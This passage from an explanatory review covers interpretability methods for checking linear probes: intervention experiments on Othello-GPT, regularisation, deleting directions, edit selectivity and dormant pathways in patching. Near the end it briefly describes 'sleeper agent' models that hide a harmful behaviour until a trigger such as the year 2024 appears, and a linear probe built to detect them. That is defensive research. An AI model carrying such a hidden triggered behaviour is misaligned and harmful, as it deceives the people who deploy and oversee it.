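Singh and colleagues then tested whether these neurons do what the trees suggest. For each playable tile, they picked two patterns that make it legal and switched off the neurons matching the first. Excluding tiles near the centre, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with the first pattern, and in 8% of positions with only the second. So the neurons contribute to the moves they seem to detect, but in most positions with the first pattern the move kept at least 10% of its probability. The researchers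 took this as a sign that the network has other mechanisms they had missed.

The heuristics are a proposal about how the network computes the board state and derives moves from it, so they are consistent with the network representing the board. Neuron L1N421 pushes activations along the same mine/theirs directions that researchers edit to change the network's moves.

One commenter on the 2024 report doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better. When a layer processes the latest move, it can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If the network finishes computing the board at layer 5, it can't use the finished boards from previous moves to compute the current one, so it has to work from unfinished boards. Rules that are usually right may be a sensible way to do that. On this view, the messy rules are partly a consequence of the architecture and are weak evidence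 about whether the network has a world model.

A student project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), found some evidence against the heuristics account. Maar looked for neurons that flip a given number of discs in a given direction. For each move, Maar kept the neurons that matched the relevant rules and replaced the activity of all the others with its average. If the matching neurons do the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped. In most layers, the result was no better than averaging every neuron. It was better only in later layers, where many neurons matched the rules and so stayed intact.

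Maar called this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but warned that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code might contain a bug. The project also suggests that the attention layers compute much of the board state by copying each disc's owner from recent positions, giving extra weight to moves that flipped the disc. This simplified account matched the layers' actual effect on 82% of occupied tiles.

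### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

The results so far concern legal moves, the task the networks were trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned Othello also uses the board state when it learns a new task.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, including a 12-layer transformer of their own. They then created 100 small tasks, each of which gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 examples from one task at a time. If the network represents games as boards, it should give the same answer for two move orders that lead to the same board, even if neither was among the examples, and it should often give different answers for different boards. They scored both tendencies from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect) and compared the transformer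 with one that had not been trained on Othello before these tasks.

| | No Othello training | Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Learning Othello didn't help the transformer on the first measure and hurt it on the second. Four other network designs improved on the first measure but got worse on the second. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

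The models seem to rely partly on something coarser than the full board, namely which moves are legal. The transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the same moves were legal on both. The researchers also trained a Mamba network, an alternative to the transformer, to output the board. It often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

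This doesn't contradict the editing experiments. Editing tests what a network uses while its weights stay fixed, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how it changes with further training. Their small tasks also used only the first ten moves of games, and random labels do little to favor one way of grouping positions over another.

On more natural tasks, Othello training helped a lot. When the transformer had to learn which colour had more discs on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy with Othello training and 75.4% without. For whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. The transformer had therefore learned something about the board that it could reuse, even though the board didn't determine how it generalised from a hundred examples.

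## Is intervention now the standard check on a probe, and when does it mislead?

Intervention is now the recommended check on any claim that a network uses what a probe finds, although some researchers still rely on other evidence. The check can give a false negative, when an edit does nothing even though the network uses the property, or a false positive, when an edit changes the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

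Barez and colleagues include a causal test among six standards for probing studies and advise researchers to treat a probe's result as a hypothesis to check with such tests. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes one of these tests, deleting the direction a probe has found, as a default step in probing work.

### What the Othello work added

Checking probes by intervention predates the Othello experiments. Barez and colleagues trace it to Giulianelli and colleagues' edits of 2018 and to amnesic probing. The Othello work added a setting where researchers can compute exactly what the correct output is after an edit. A short program can list every legal move on an edited board, whereas nobody can list the words that should follow an edit that makes a film review more hostile. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, chose one of their test networks for the same reason. The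 network predicts symbols from a simple random process, so they could calculate the right prediction for any edited state.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, ICML 2026) extends the Othello method to networks trained on mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and outflanked discs vanish instead of flipping. The researchers trained a linear probe for each game, then used one game's probe to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, and far better than a null intervention.

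The probe directions for this variant and for ordinary Othello were only moderately similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means identical directions. This would have made it hard to tell from the directions alone whether the network kept one board representation or two. The edits suggest that the two games share one representation. However, Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once, and they warn that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

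In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) applied a similar test to a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Keyon Vafa and colleagues had concluded in 2024 from the routes the network produced that it was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the activations there and subtracting the overall average. They then took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, subtracted the vector for its real position, and added the vector for another intersection one move from the same destination but in a different direction.

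With the edit, the network's top-ranked move was the right one from the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% with random intersection vectors. The researchers had used the same 200 cases to choose the strength of the edit. But the edit also raised the average probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9% across a larger set of 24,877 cases.

Yuan and Søgaard defend their claim about seven Othello models without editing activations. They show that the models predict legal moves, that a linear map can closely align one model's activations with another's, and that projections of the moves reflect the layout of the board. They consider this stronger evidence than probing, because a trained probe can pick up spurious correlations. But these results do little to show whether the models use a board, because the aligned activations come from the last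 layer, where two models that predict the same legal moves should have similar activations however they compute those moves.

### An accurate probe can point in the wrong direction

Beckmann and colleagues also tried editing the taxi's position with a linear probe. At its best layer, the probe identified the current intersection with 98.1% accuracy, almost as well as the averaged vectors (99.7%). But edits along its directions succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases.

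Emneby and colleagues explain how a gap like this can arise for regression probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. They describe the activations by their principal components, a set of directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on each direction is then

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, variance is the coordinate's own variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Adding this penalty is called regularisation, and an ordinary least-squares probe has $\lambda = 0$. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, the denominator is tiny, and even a chance covariance produces a huge weight.

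Suppose a network uses direction A and ignores direction B. There are 100 examples, and the target has a variance of 1.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with target | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.2 | 10 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 100$ | 0.16 | 0.001 |

The covariance along B is about what chance would produce with 100 examples. The coordinate along B hardly changes, so it barely affects the unregularised probe's predictions, but the probe's direction lies 89 degrees from A. An edit along that direction mostly changes something the network doesn't use. With the penalty, the probe points almost exactly along A.

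Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained probes to predict people's birth years, then took pairs of people and replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with the other's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted birth decade for the first person should move to the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unregularised probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 with a regularised one. It was 6.4 with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising the effect of the edit.

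Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the fault. It did for Llama-2-7B, where the unregularised probe predicted birth years in new data less accurately than the regularised one. In the toy network, the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate on new sequences, yet edits made with it did almost nothing.

The proposed remedy is to fit probes with a range of penalties and keep the one whose edits work best, rather than the one that decodes best. Too large a penalty makes the edits worse again. The theory covers only probes that predict continuous quantities, while most probes, including those for Othello, are classifiers.

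In a related mismatch, some of what a truthfulness probe weighted most heavily had little effect on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features. Removing 23 features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped 10.5% of the model's true/false answers. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing 23 random features flipped 1.0%.

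### Deleting a direction can leave the information in place

In Jiang's example, an activation stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can recover $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate.

If the network uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need $y$. Either way, the experiment hasn't tested what the network does without the information.

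Jiang checks the deletion by training a new probe afterward. In small networks trained on three tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, the new probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. The remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, as in amnesic probing, and to compare the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

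On two of the tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions. Deleting only one direction made representations look unimportant even though the networks depended heavily on them.

The corrected test is crude, often removing close to 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, and in many runs the probe still beat chance when Jiang stopped. The random deletions remove the same number of directions, but they don't match how much the activations vary along those directions. On the third task, the random deletions did so much damage that Jiang had to compare results after only 32 deletions. A linear test can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

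In one run, however, a new probe performed close to chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. The network in that run did not need linearly decodable information at that layer.

### An edit can change more than its target

Suppose a researcher edits BERT's activations for "the boy with the keys … the door" so that the model represents the subject as plural, and the model switches from "locks" to "lock". If the edit also changed how the model represents "keys", either change might have caused the switch.

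Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure this with two scores. *Completeness* is how fully the edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.) Both scores come from validation probes, which the researchers train on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. For an edit that gives a property a new value,

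$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's prediction after the edit, $P^*$ puts all the probability on the new value, and $\delta$ is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity uses the same distance to compare predictions for another property before and after the edit, rescaled so that 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does badly on either one can't score well.

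Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, trying to change the subject's grammatical number without changing the other noun's. These are the last-layer scores for each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the value, linear probe (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Change the value, gradient through nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
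| Change the value, gradient through nonlinear probe (AutoAttack) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Change the value, gradient through nonlinear probe (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Remove the property, linear (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove the property, linear (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear method that changes the property's value was best in layers 10 to 12, so no method is a safe default at every layer. Researchers can address this by measuring completeness and selectivity at the layer they edit, adjusting the strength of the edit, and giving the property a new value where possible instead of removing it.

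The low scores for removal may partly come from how removal was measured. Every real subject is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation with no grammatical number. The experiment also covers only one model and two properties.

An edit to one tile in Othello-GPT's activations should leave the other 63 tiles unchanged. Comparing predicted moves with legal moves catches unwanted changes to the other tiles only when those changes affect which moves the network ranks highest.

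### An edit can open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can produce exactly the right output through a route the network doesn't normally use. They study patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, they compute

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v,$$

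where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ comes from the other run.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but isn't used to compute the output. The second is used but is always zero, so the input affects the output only through the third.

If $x = 1$ and we patch from a run with $x' = 5$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two values, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what a successful patch would give, even though the third value did not change. The patch used the difference in the first value between the two runs to make the second value nonzero.

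Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands milk to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the 46.7% reduction shrank to 13.5%.

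A direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The same correction reduced this effect much less, to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary examples of how networks spread information across neurons. They argue that the correction would also rule out the third value in the toy network, which obviously carries the signal. By their calculation, removing its disconnected part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

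That figure comes from using a vector with length less than 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the suspicious direction also gives 5 after the same correction, so the correction doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions.

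The GPT-2 result is therefore more informative, but Wu and colleagues think it is weak. The patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components carry this signal, so a single component can matter without changing the final answer on its own. Either way, the direction is poor evidence that the layer normally supplies the order of the names, because patching the whole layer doesn't have the same effect.

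In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the toy network the sum is exact. Patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds 4 to the output, patching the third value adds 4, and patching the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, subtracts 4. The total is 4, which is also the effect of patching everything. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only when patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

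Some training objectives favour such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to make the target answer as likely as possible, one direction in a small Qwen model shifted its classification of film reviews three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess across their experiments disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. By this standard, even Makelov and colleagues' better direction has some excess, because its effect was larger than the 123.6% produced by patching the full residual stream.

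The Othello probes are less exposed to this bias because researchers trained them to predict the board, not to change the moves. To explain the results, a dormant pathway would also have had to produce the right legal moves for a thousand different edits.

### Sufficient or necessary?

Setting a representation to a new value tests whether changing it is *sufficient* to change the output. To show that the representation is *necessary*, researchers have to remove the information it encodes and see whether the network can still do the task.

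The Othello edits show that changing the network's internal board is sufficient to change which moves it predicts. They replace one board with another but never remove the board altogether. The activations for earlier moves still fit the real game, so any other route to the legal moves must have been too weak to override the edited board. The edits can't rule out that such a route would work if the board were missing.

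Neither test is needed when a probe is used only as a detector, because a detector can work even if it picks up a by-product that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that starts only when a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear detector for this behaviour. Given one random input with the trigger and one without, it scored the input with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

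A probe needs testing on the kinds of input it will be used on, because if it detects only a by-product of the behaviour, that by-product may stop accompanying the behaviour when conditions change. Barez and colleagues also advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe or aligned.

### Checks for an accurate probe

1. Decide what the probe is for. If it is only a detector, test it on new data from realistic conditions and stop there.
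2. Run the same probe on a network with random weights, and prefer the simplest probe that works.
3. Work out what the output should be after an edit, then compare the edit with no edit and with random edits of the same size.
4. If the edit fails, try other layers, stronger regularisation and averaged vectors before concluding that the network ignores the property.
5. Use separately trained probes to check that the edit changed the target and left other properties alone.
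6. Compare the effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place, especially if the direction came from optimising the output.
7. Before claiming that the network needs the information, delete it until a new probe fails, and compare the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions.
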